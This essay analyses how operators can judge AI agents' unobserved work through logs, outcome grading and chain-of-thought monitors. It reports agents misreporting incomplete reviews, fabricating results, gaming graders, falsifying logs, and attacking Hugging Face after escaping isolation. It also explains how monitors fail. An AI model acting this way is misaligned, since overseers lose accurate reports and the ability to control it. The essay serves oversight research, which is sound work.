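If agents reliably reported what they had skipped, overseers would need fewer records. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, so it began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. In incomplete runs, the models claimed a complete review 48.4% of the time and misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, 93.6% of the time.

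Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may still have helped. It also covered a different situation, and an agent that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it left a tedious one half done. Still, the result is a poor basis for trusting these models' accounts of how much they read.

In both model families that Smyth and colleagues compared, the more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to use sub-agents helped them cover more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that graders may prefer a report that claims completeness to one that discloses a gap, in which case training would penalise candour.

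Agents are more reliable about failures that are clearly marked in their tools' responses. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Making tools return a clear error would therefore easily prevent some invented work. It would not help with the file reviews, where no tool had failed and the agents already had the record of what they had opened.

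### The attack on Hugging Face

Unseen activity can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

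METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The agents had tried to falsify these records, and about 7% contained some false entries, all small. Greenblatt (2026), who took part for Redwood, wrote in a summary that the agents changed some logs they could reach, but that the investigators did not see them alter the authoritative record. This is good evidence for storing logs where agents cannot write to them.

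The incident is weaker evidence for withholding credit. The agents did not want credit for their messages, so a rule that unrecorded work earns no credit would not have deterred them. The transcripts existed and OpenAI still missed the attack, so a lack of records was not the main problem. Even afterwards, METR had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable, and its data still lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

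Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted independent researchers to run those investigations or at least review them. Its proposal makes someone responsible for reading the records, which a rule that credits only recorded work does not do.

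### Bills for reasoning that the buyer cannot count

Buyers pay for every reasoning token that model providers withhold. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoIn* that these hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. They cite one test run of o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A dishonest provider could report tokens that the model never generated, or pad the reasoning with filler. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls both practices "token inflation".

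The token count also matters to an operator who is not worried about the bill, because for an agent like B it may be the only evidence that the model spent a seven-minute gap reasoning. An operator who cannot verify the count has no way to verify that work.

CoIn is a procedure for checking a bill without revealing the reasoning to the buyer. It needs a trusted outside auditor and works as follows:

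1. The seller divides the hidden reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. It converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a model that the auditor has chosen.
2. The seller turns each token's embeddings into a hash, a short code that changes if the underlying data change. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code remains. The seller gives that final code to the auditor and can no longer alter the set of tokens unnoticed.
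3. A buyer who doubts the bill selects some of the blocks, by default 30%, and about a tenth of the tokens in each. The seller hands over the embeddings for those tokens, and the auditor checks that they lead to the same final code.
4. Two small neural networks look for filler. One scores whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores whether the block is relevant to the answer.
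5. If the scores are good enough, the bill passes. If not, the buyer selects another block, and the audit continues until the bill passes or no blocks remain. A bill that never passes counts as inflated, and the buyer may ask the seller to disclose the reasoning itself.

Sun and colleagues report that CoIn caught 94.7% of inflated bills when the seller added three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake. When the seller added no fake tokens, the check of tokens against blocks was still wrong about 17% of the time, and the check of blocks against answers about 12%. The full audit gives an honest seller further chances after a failed check, so its overall error rate will differ from both.

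Some of those mistakes occur because real reasoning includes dead ends. An agent may use a thousand tokens ruling out a faulty database before it finds the bug in the login code, and those tokens will look irrelevant to the final answer. When the researchers showed a language model the honest blocks that their own check had rejected, it rejected 36.7% of them too. An auditor who credits only reasoning that visibly contributes to the answer will therefore mark down some legitimate work even when it is recorded.

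CoIn has a more serious weakness, which is that the seller supplies the evidence the auditor checks. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest seller could therefore pass CoIn and two other audits with inflated counts. An operator has the same problem if it asks an agent to write its own activity log.

The other two audits have different limits. PALACE, from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and answer alone. It doesn't need the seller's cooperation on each bill, but two agents can reach the same answer after very different amounts of reasoning. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) addresses a narrower form of cheating, such as charging for "Morocco" as three tokens when the model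 produced it as one. Its audit compares reported counts with the average number of tokens the model would use for the same text and adds up the evidence over many answers. It caught cheating within about 70 answers while keeping the chance of accusing an honest seller below 5%. But the auditor needs the text and the model's probabilities, so the method cannot count hidden reasoning.

Random checks backed by stronger proof look more promising. In Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), *IMMACULATE*, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and, after receiving an answer, demands a cryptographic or hardware-backed proof of how the seller produced it. Suppose a seller cheats on one request in ten, and a check exposes only 1% of the cheating it examines. Each check then has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and the chance that 3,000 checks expose at least one case is

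$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.01)^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

Guo and colleagues measured how well they could detect sellers that secretly used a cheaper model or less precise arithmetic. The estimated rate of false accusations was below one in 100,000 requests. For inflated token counts, they offer a mathematical proof but no separate experiment.

None of these experiments found a commercial seller padding its hidden reasoning. The closest evidence comes from companies that resell access to other firms' models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compared ten resellers' charges for GPT-4o with their published prices. Eight matched, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. GPT-4o does not produce hidden reasoning, so the comparison cannot show whether sellers pad it. Even without evidence that sellers abuse buyers' trust, the research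 establishes that buyers have to trust the count, which is enough for the argument about credit.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Other articles require the companies that provide or deploy these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

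These duties do not apply yet. The main group was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now take effect on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that fixes bugs in ordinary software would usually fall into neither category.

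Article 12 requires companies to build systems that leave records, which supports the design part of the position. It does not require anyone to discount unrecorded work, and the relevant events that must be recorded need not include a model's reasoning. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite Article 74(13), which lets market regulators go beyond these records and obtain a high-risk system's source code if the provider's documents and other tests have proved insufficient.

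### Records in place of work

The main objection is that requiring records can lead agents to produce records instead of work, such as the 36 empty calls that would raise Agent B's score. Researchers who model the problem formally use the term "overjustification" for an agent giving up real value to make its work visible.

Graders that read logs do make the mistake this objection predicts. In AppWorld, Advani found agents that read data without changing anything and then claimed to have finished. AI judges tended to believe them, because the judges took longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them for signs of cheating.

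Defenders reply that the agent does not have to stop working to document itself, because the harness automatically logs every tool call. The overhead for the operator can also be small. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces signed receipts for model calls and matches each accepted call to exactly one charge, which added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. In IMMACULATE, keeping records for random audits reduced a server's output by 1% or less.

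How well the reply works depends on the kind of unobserved work:

| Unobserved work | What could record it automatically | Does the reply hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside one script | A monitor in the operating system | Yes |
| Waiting | Start and end times for each wait | Yes |
| Sub-agents and background jobs | Logs that share one task number | Yes, if the other system keeps a log and shares it |
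| Reuse of earlier results | A link from the stored notes to the session that produced them | Only if the older log survives |
| Work lost when logging fails | A local copy that the program resends | Mostly, though saving it may slow the agent |
| Hidden reasoning text | The model provider's own records | Only if the provider releases them |
| Computation that produces no text | No ordinary log | No |

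The reply is weakest for the last two kinds, which include most of what Agent B did. A signed receipt could confirm that the model generated 5,000 reasoning tokens, but not that they concerned the bug. The operator could ask B to write an explanation afterwards, but that would take extra work and produce another self-report of the kind that proved unreliable in the file reviews.

Automatic logging also doesn't change the agent's incentives. If a score rises with the number of calls, empty calls still raise it. Defenders can avoid this by using the log to check specific claims instead of counting its entries, as Smyth and colleagues did when they compared the claim "I read every file" with the lines that had reached the agent. But if a developer used even that check as a reward, passing it would become easier than doing the task. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than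 half of the lines, and an agent could pass by reading one distinctive line from each file.

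## The case for judging results instead of activity

The simplest way to stop an agent from gaming its log is to leave the log out of the score. Under outcome grading, an evaluator scores the final result or state and ignores the steps that led to it. Two agents that deliver the same bug fix get the same grade, even if one makes ten times as many tool calls. Defenders of outcome grading argue that when somebody can check the result, the number and kind of steps should not affect the score, because the operator asked for the result and the steps are only a means to it.

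Grading outcomes also makes most gaps in the log irrelevant to the score. An agent may reason out of view, use notes from the previous day's session, or pack many steps into one script. The evaluator grades only what this work produces, so they don't have to guess how much of it the log missed.

### Checking code and checking a database

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. The evaluator then checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass, and that the tests that passed before still do. Suppose a calendar program wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years. An agent that makes the program accept 29 February in every year would pass the tests that used to fail, but it would now fail any existing test that checks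 that 29 February 2025 is rejected.

τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, checks the database after the agent finishes. For example, a simulated customer might ask the agent to cancel reservations A and B and keep a third. The evaluator compares the final database with a record, made in advance, of what it should contain. The agent fails if it tells the customer that both reservations are cancelled but leaves B in place.

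The alternative is to compare the agent's steps with a reference path, a list of tool calls that solves the task. The example below is invented.

| Step | Reference path | Agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the customer | Look up the customer |
| 2 | Read reservation A | Read reservation B |
| 3 | Read reservation B | Read reservation A |
| 4 | Cancel A | Cancel B |
| 5 | Cancel B | Cancel A |

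Both paths leave the database in the same state, but a grader that compares the lists position by position gives the agent 20%, because only the first call matches. If the agent had run all five steps inside one script, none would have matched. *DynSTEER* (2026), which proposes a more flexible way to evaluate agents' steps, criticises existing graders for relying mostly on a single reference path and so penalising legitimate exploration.

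### Current guidance

Anthropic advises developers against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. The company says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, gives similar advice for complex tasks, but the language-model judge it suggests also considers whether the agent's steps were safe. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) shows its judge a reference path but instructs the judge to treat it as one possible solution.

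Some developers still reward matching steps in training. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes training tool-using agents with the reward

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}},$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's calls match the reference, $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final databases, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises unnecessarily long sequences of calls. If $\alpha$ is one half and the length penalty is zero, an agent that reaches the right database by calls that match nothing earns 0.5, while the reference path earns 1. The paper itself notes that valid paths may differ in the order of their calls, and it combines the measures because it considers neither sufficient alone.

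A check on the final state can be too narrow, just as a reference path can. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Some of METR's tasks had a different problem. Agents were told to reach a stated score but were graded on exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. Outcome grading therefore depends on someone writing a good description of success.

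### How often graders get it wrong

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four tests of tool use with those of experts who read the full record of each run. The verdicts differed on 92 of 496 tasks, or 18.5%. The rate ranged from 9.8% for τ²-bench to 30.5% for LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as judge.

Some of these errors came from checking too much, and others from checking too little. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the expected state and correctly answered $708. It failed because the grader searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another case, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either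 return. The agent passed because the expected final database was the same as the starting one.

The study's headline figure is less direct support for outcome grading than it may appear, because Vaghasiya and colleagues did not grade the same runs both by steps and by results, and several of the faulty graders already looked mainly at results. They also tested their own alternative, which checks the final state with fixed rules and uses a language model only to judge matters such as the quality of communication. It agreed with experts in 95.5% of 420 cases, and in all 19 disagreements it rejected work that the experts accepted. But the researchers designed this test themselves and used different tasks, so the figure cannot be fairly compared with those for the other four.

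### When strong rewards backfire

The economic argument against rewarding activity comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

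In a version with two tasks, the employer pays a bonus for the measured task and nothing extra for the other. The worker does more of the measured task until the last hour is no longer worth the bonus. If time spent on one task makes the other more tiring, the worker also cuts back on the unmeasured task. The best bonus is

$$b^* = \frac{v_1 - v_2\,\dfrac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(c_{11} - \dfrac{c_{12}^2}{c_{22}}\right)}.$$

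$v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $c_{11}$ and $c_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and $c_{12}$ measures how much an hour on one task adds to the burden of the other. The ratio $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is therefore the time lost from the unmeasured task for each hour gained on the measured one. The denominator lowers the bonus when the measure is noisy (a large $\sigma^2$) and the worker dislikes risk (a large $r$).

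Suppose a programmer spends $e_1$ hours a day on features that automatic tests cover and $e_2$ hours on making the code secure and readable, which the tests miss. The cost of this effort to the programmer, in dollars, is

$$C = 5e_1^2 + 5e_2^2 + 5e_1e_2 - 60(e_1+e_2).$$

The last term represents the programmer's willingness to do some work for a flat salary. With no bonus, the cost is lowest at four hours on each task. Here $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is one half, so the programmer spends one hour less on the rest for every two hours added to the tested work. The table shows the value of a day's work minus the extra cost of effort, which the employer has to compensate the programmer for. An hour of tested work is worth $60 in both of the last two columns.

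| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Extra cost of effort | Net value if an untested hour is worth $60 | Net value if an untested hour is worth $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $0 | $480 | $720 |
| $30 | 8 | 2 | $60 | $540 | $660 |
| $60 | 12 | 0 | $240 | $480 | $480 |

When tested and untested work are equally valuable, the best bonus is $30, half of what a tested hour is worth. When untested work is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, even though the tests measure the programmer's hours perfectly. With a $60 bonus, the programmer works a 12-hour day, but the employer gains nothing from the extra hours because the programmer stops doing the more valuable untested work.

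Unlike a human worker, an AI agent doesn't get tired or have a salary to protect from risk, but it does have a limited budget of time and tokens. If its reward in training depends on tool calls, careful reasoning uses up that budget without earning reward, just as untested work does. Rewarding the result instead helps because the result is closer to what the operator wants.

The same argument limits outcome grading, since a developer who rewards an agent only for passing tests gives it no reason to make its code secure or readable if the tests don't check for those qualities. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis therefore supports strong rewards for results when the check covers most of what matters, and weaker ones when it covers little. They also showed that an employer can sometimes do better by banning some activities, such as outside jobs during working hours, than by raising the bonus.

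### Cheating on the check

An agent can also pass a check without doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

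METR found that the model's score depended heavily on how these attempts were detected and treated. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, passes the check on 15 by cheating and fails the other 25. It scores 75% if cheating counts as success and 60% if it counts as failure. If the evaluator drops the 15 tasks, it scores 60 out of 85, or about 71%. The evaluator can't tell which figure to use from the final results alone, because a copied answer and a worked-out answer may be identical.

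Evaluators can make cheating harder by keeping tests and answers where the agent cannot reach them, and by testing solutions on new inputs for which a copied answer would be wrong. They will still miss some tricks unless somebody looks at how the agent reached its result. This is one reason Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts and do not trust a score until someone has read them. A defender of outcome grading can accept this practice, since reading transcripts gives the agent no points for its steps.

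### Harm on the way to a correct result

An agent may break a rule and still reach the correct final state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which agents serve airline and shop customers under a written policy. They kept the benchmark's test of the result and added six checks, including whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one of these checks, depending on the model and type of customer.

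The added checks changed which model scored higher. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on 68% of the shop tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 61%. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes that passed all six checks, Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

GPT-5 judged the runs, and a manual review of all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt confirmed about 95% of them. Actions that broke the airline's policy made up between 24% and 35% of the violations in those runs, depending on the model. Most of the others were false statements, such as invented flight details or rules. These can hurt a customer, but an outcome grader could catch many of them by treating what the agent told the customer as part of the result. The forbidden actions are harder to catch this way because they may leave no trace in the final state.

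*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found an even higher rate of hidden violations, but some were trivial. In 48 of 58 runs that earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, broke at least one procedural rule. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This need not affect the result or harm anyone, so an operator who failed every such run would mostly be penalizing breaches of form.

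### Work without a reliable check

Outcome grading has least to offer when nobody can say quickly whether the result is good. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 capability report, says in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length has kept doubling roughly every 3.6 months and has reached about a working week. For tasks that long, METR mostly had to estimate the human times as well.

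METR also added a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress on test design, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"; a year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. According to Faisal, Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

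These tasks make outcome grading slow and expensive, but that is no reason for an operator to count steps instead. METR's staff judged the designs the models produced, and 200 logged tool calls would not have made a useless design useful. Expert review can be practical for a sample of ordinary tasks: Vaghasiya and colleagues' reviewers needed 89 hours for 496 runs, or about 11 minutes each. Judging a week of research would take far longer, and the experts might disagree.

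The shortage of reliable checks also affects what models learn. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily use the results as a reward. It cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument, since developers put their effort into the tasks they can measure. An agent's record on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its work on other tasks.

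Sometimes an operator can create a check. In a security review, for example, the operator can plant known flaws in some of the files, as Smyth and colleagues did, and see how many the agent reports. This tests the agent's general thoroughness, but a clean report on the real files remains hard to verify.

### Limits without points for activity

Defenders of outcome grading can deal with forbidden actions by setting limits that remove credit and never add it. Cao and colleagues' stricter measure has this form. In simplified notation, the score is

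$$S = R \times G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_n,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise, and each $G$ is 1 unless the agent broke a particular rule. If an agent corrects a customer's booking but reads another customer's payment details on the way, its score is zero. An agent that makes 36 pointless calls gains nothing from them, and one that reasons silently for seven minutes loses nothing.

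Judging results can also cover some required steps. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and refund no more than $100. An evaluator can express the first requirement as a rule against refunds to unverified customers. The agent then needs one successful verification and gets no extra credit for a second.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their version treats every violation as equally serious, so misquoting a rule is penalized as heavily as breaking it. They suggest weighting violations by risk. Their policy checks also depend on written rules, so the checks cannot catch an agent that breaks an unwritten norm any experienced clerk would know.

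Limits can also favour agents whose work is less visible. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the steps it sees, and a single flag sets the score to zero. An honest agent with 40 visible steps has about a 67% chance of avoiding a false alarm, compared with 96% for one with four. A guilty agent gains even more from hiding its steps, because a rule that relies on the log cannot penalise a violation the log doesn't record.

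Operators can avoid part of this problem by blocking forbidden actions instead of looking for them afterwards. A refund tool that blocks payments to unverified customers enforces the rule even if the log records little. Blocking works well for a customer-service agent with a dozen tools. It is harder for a coding agent that can write and run its own programs, because the operator would have to anticipate the many ways a program could do the same harm.

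## The case for monitoring the agent's reasoning as well

Agent B reasoned for nine of its ten minutes, and an operator can't tell what it was doing from its log or from a test of the finished fix. Another way to fill that gap is to let the monitor read the reasoning. Much of an agent's unobserved work is text that the model wrote and its provider withheld, so people who favour this approach see little point in arguing over how to interpret pauses in the log. An operator who can read the text might find that a seven-minute pause contains several pages about two colliding database writes, or a plan to run one test out of sixty and report that everything passed.

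### What each monitor receives

The monitor is usually a second language model. Developers give it a record of the run and a question, such as whether the agent wrote code that works only on the visible tests, and it outputs either a yes or no or a score. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, quotes the company's definitions of three monitors, each of which receives a different record.

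| Monitor | Task and other inputs | Chain of thought | Tool calls and their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasoning-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full-context | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow function, and its final code contains a stored table of answers for 20 inputs. The agent might write in its reasoning that the speed test uses only those 20 inputs, so storing their answers is enough to pass, which would be cheating. Or it might write that those inputs make up most of the customers' requests, in which case the table is a sensible cache. The code is the same in both cases, so a monitor needs the agent's reasoning to distinguish them reliably.

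OpenAI's action-only monitor still reads the contents of tool calls and their results. An operator who keeps the default log settings sees mostly names, sizes and times, so comparing that monitor with one that also reads the agent's reasoning probably understates how much the operator would gain from seeing the reasoning.

### Tests with and without the reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI shaped this research in March 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), they argued for asking whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether the text faithfully describes what happens inside the model, which nobody can yet measure directly.

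*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) introduced a set of tests that OpenAI still uses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an agent performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the agent did, and researchers compare that answer with a grader's. In some tests, the researchers slip a hint into the task, and the monitor has to say whether the hint changed the agent's answer. In others, the agent solves maths problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took. In a third group, the question is about the output, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task. The maths problems come closest to crediting unobserved work, because the monitor has to recognise honest steps that the answer alone may not reveal.

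Monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, both in Guan and colleagues' original tests and in OpenAI's tests of Astra in September 2026. Longer reasoning generally made an agent easier to judge. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running.

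What these results mean for honest agents is less clear. OpenAI sums up each monitor with a score called g-mean², which in its simplest form is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of honest runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 90% of honest ones has a combined score of 0.81. A monitor that catches 99% and clears 82% also scores 0.81, but it wrongly flags 18 of every 100 honest runs instead of 10. An operator who worries about legitimate work that the logs miss mainly needs to know this false alarm rate, and a higher combined score doesn't guarantee a lower false alarm rate.

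OpenAI describes how some of the false alarms arose. On a set of coding tasks that the agent could not complete honestly, the monitor flagged runs in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not cheated. The reasoning in these runs looked suspicious because it mentioned hacks the model had tried and then removed, adjustments made against the test set, and timing tricks. Astra scored slightly better than Sol on this test when its reasoning was long, but OpenAI does not consider this a real improvement because the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

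An agent that considers a shortcut in its written reasoning and rejects it can therefore look worse than one that never mentioned it. This reverses Agent B's problem, because here the score falls as more of the work becomes visible. An operator can reduce the risk by asking the monitor what the agent finally did and requiring it to cite evidence from the finished code.

Monitoring the reasoning alone causes other mistakes. One of OpenAI's tests covers actions that need a user's consent. Some of the reasoning-only monitor's errors arose because the user approved the action in a later message that the monitor could not see. An operator who can read the reasoning still needs the log to know what the agent had permission to do.

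### How much the reasoning can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out a limit on how much reading the reasoning can help. In their notation, $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ the attribute the monitor looks for. For a coding agent, $X$ might be a bug report with two visible tests, $O$ the patch, and $Y$ whether the patch merely memorises the answers to those tests. The model reads $X$ and writes $Z$, then uses both to produce $O$. $Y$ depends on $O$ and possibly on $X$.

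The limit depends on mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, an agent's plan to store the test answers helps a monitor predict whether the agent will cheat in its patch, but its preference for short variable names does not. The limit uses *conditional* mutual information, written $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, which counts only the information that the reasoning adds to the prompt. If the prompt describes a task that nobody could complete honestly, a monitor can already infer cheating from any patch that passes, so the reasoning adds little.

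Let $\delta$ be the gain in accuracy when an ideal monitor reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues show that

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

The monitor's guesses can improve only if the agent's reasoning changes the probabilities the monitor assigns, and the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the total size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this total to the square root of twice the divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average of that divergence over all cases equals the mutual information. Because the square-root curve flattens as it rises, the average of the square roots cannot exceed the square root of the average, which gives the bound.

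The numbers below are invented. Given only the prompt, there is an even chance that the agent cheats, so a monitor that reads only the prompt is right half the time. Information is measured in natural units (nats). The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds provides about 0.69 nats.

| Chance of cheating after reading the reasoning | Information | Limit on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
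| Always 50% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 40% or 60%, equally often | 0.020 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 10% or 90%, equally often | 0.368 | 86 points | 40 points |

When the reasoning is informative, the limit is only a loose bound on how much a monitor can gain from reading it. But if the text carries no information about the attribute, no monitor, however capable, can gain anything from it.

The reasoning may give a monitor information about the attribute without making it more accurate. Suppose the chance of cheating is 10% given the prompt alone, and reading the reasoning raises it to 20% in a third of cases and lowers it to 5% in the rest. The best guess is still "no cheating" every time, so the monitor is right as often as before. An operator could still use the difference between the 20% and 5% cases to decide which runs a person should review.

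Reasoning may also predict the output well without revealing anything about the attribute. Anwar and colleagues divide the information that reasoning gives about the output into two parts: information about the attribute, and information about the rest of the output once the attribute is known. The variable names belong in the second part. A model can therefore need its chain of thought to solve a task, and write it out in detail, while a monitor learns nothing about the attribute from it.

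Real monitors are less accurate than ideal ones, and Anwar and colleagues trace the loss to two kinds of error. An *information gap* occurs when the monitor wrongly predicts what the agent will do from its reasoning, perhaps because the agent writes in a shorthand that the monitor misinterprets. An *elicitation error* occurs when the monitor would misjudge the attribute even given the agent's exact output. For example, it might detect that the agent stored the test answers but classify this as ordinary optimisation. The loss of accuracy is at most the square root of twice the sum of the two errors.

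Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models. Developers can reduce it with a stronger monitor, more computing time or a clearer question. They can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and output. In theory, a monitor that runs on a copy of the agent's model has no such gap. The false alarms about hacks that Sol had removed look more like elicitation errors, since the monitor seems to have interpreted the text correctly but misclassified the finished work.

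The bound compares a reasoning monitor with one that reads only the prompt, so it does not show that monitoring reasoning works better than monitoring actions. In this model the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor that had both would gain nothing from the reasoning. The advantage OpenAI measured must come from something the bound leaves out, such as cheating being easier to recognise in a sentence of English than in 300 lines of code. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for this.

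They also doubt whether it applies when the monitor judges the process instead of the output. Judging Agent B's seven minutes means judging the process, because a correct fix looks the same whether the agent worked hard on it or recalled it at once. An operator can use the mathematics to work out what the reasoning has to contain to be useful, but not how much credit to give for effort that doesn't show in the result.

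### Readable text that leaves work out

Reading the agent's reasoning helps the monitor only if the agent wrote that reasoning down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this with two scores from 0 to 4. *Legibility* measures whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* measures whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the reasoning of five models on hard problems the models had answered correctly. Average coverage ranged from 95% to 99% of the maximum, though some answers never appeared in the reasoning.

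Those models are now old, and Emmons and colleagues chose hard problems because a model may solve an easy one without writing out its reasoning. An agent's ordinary work includes many easy steps, and more steps become easy as models improve.

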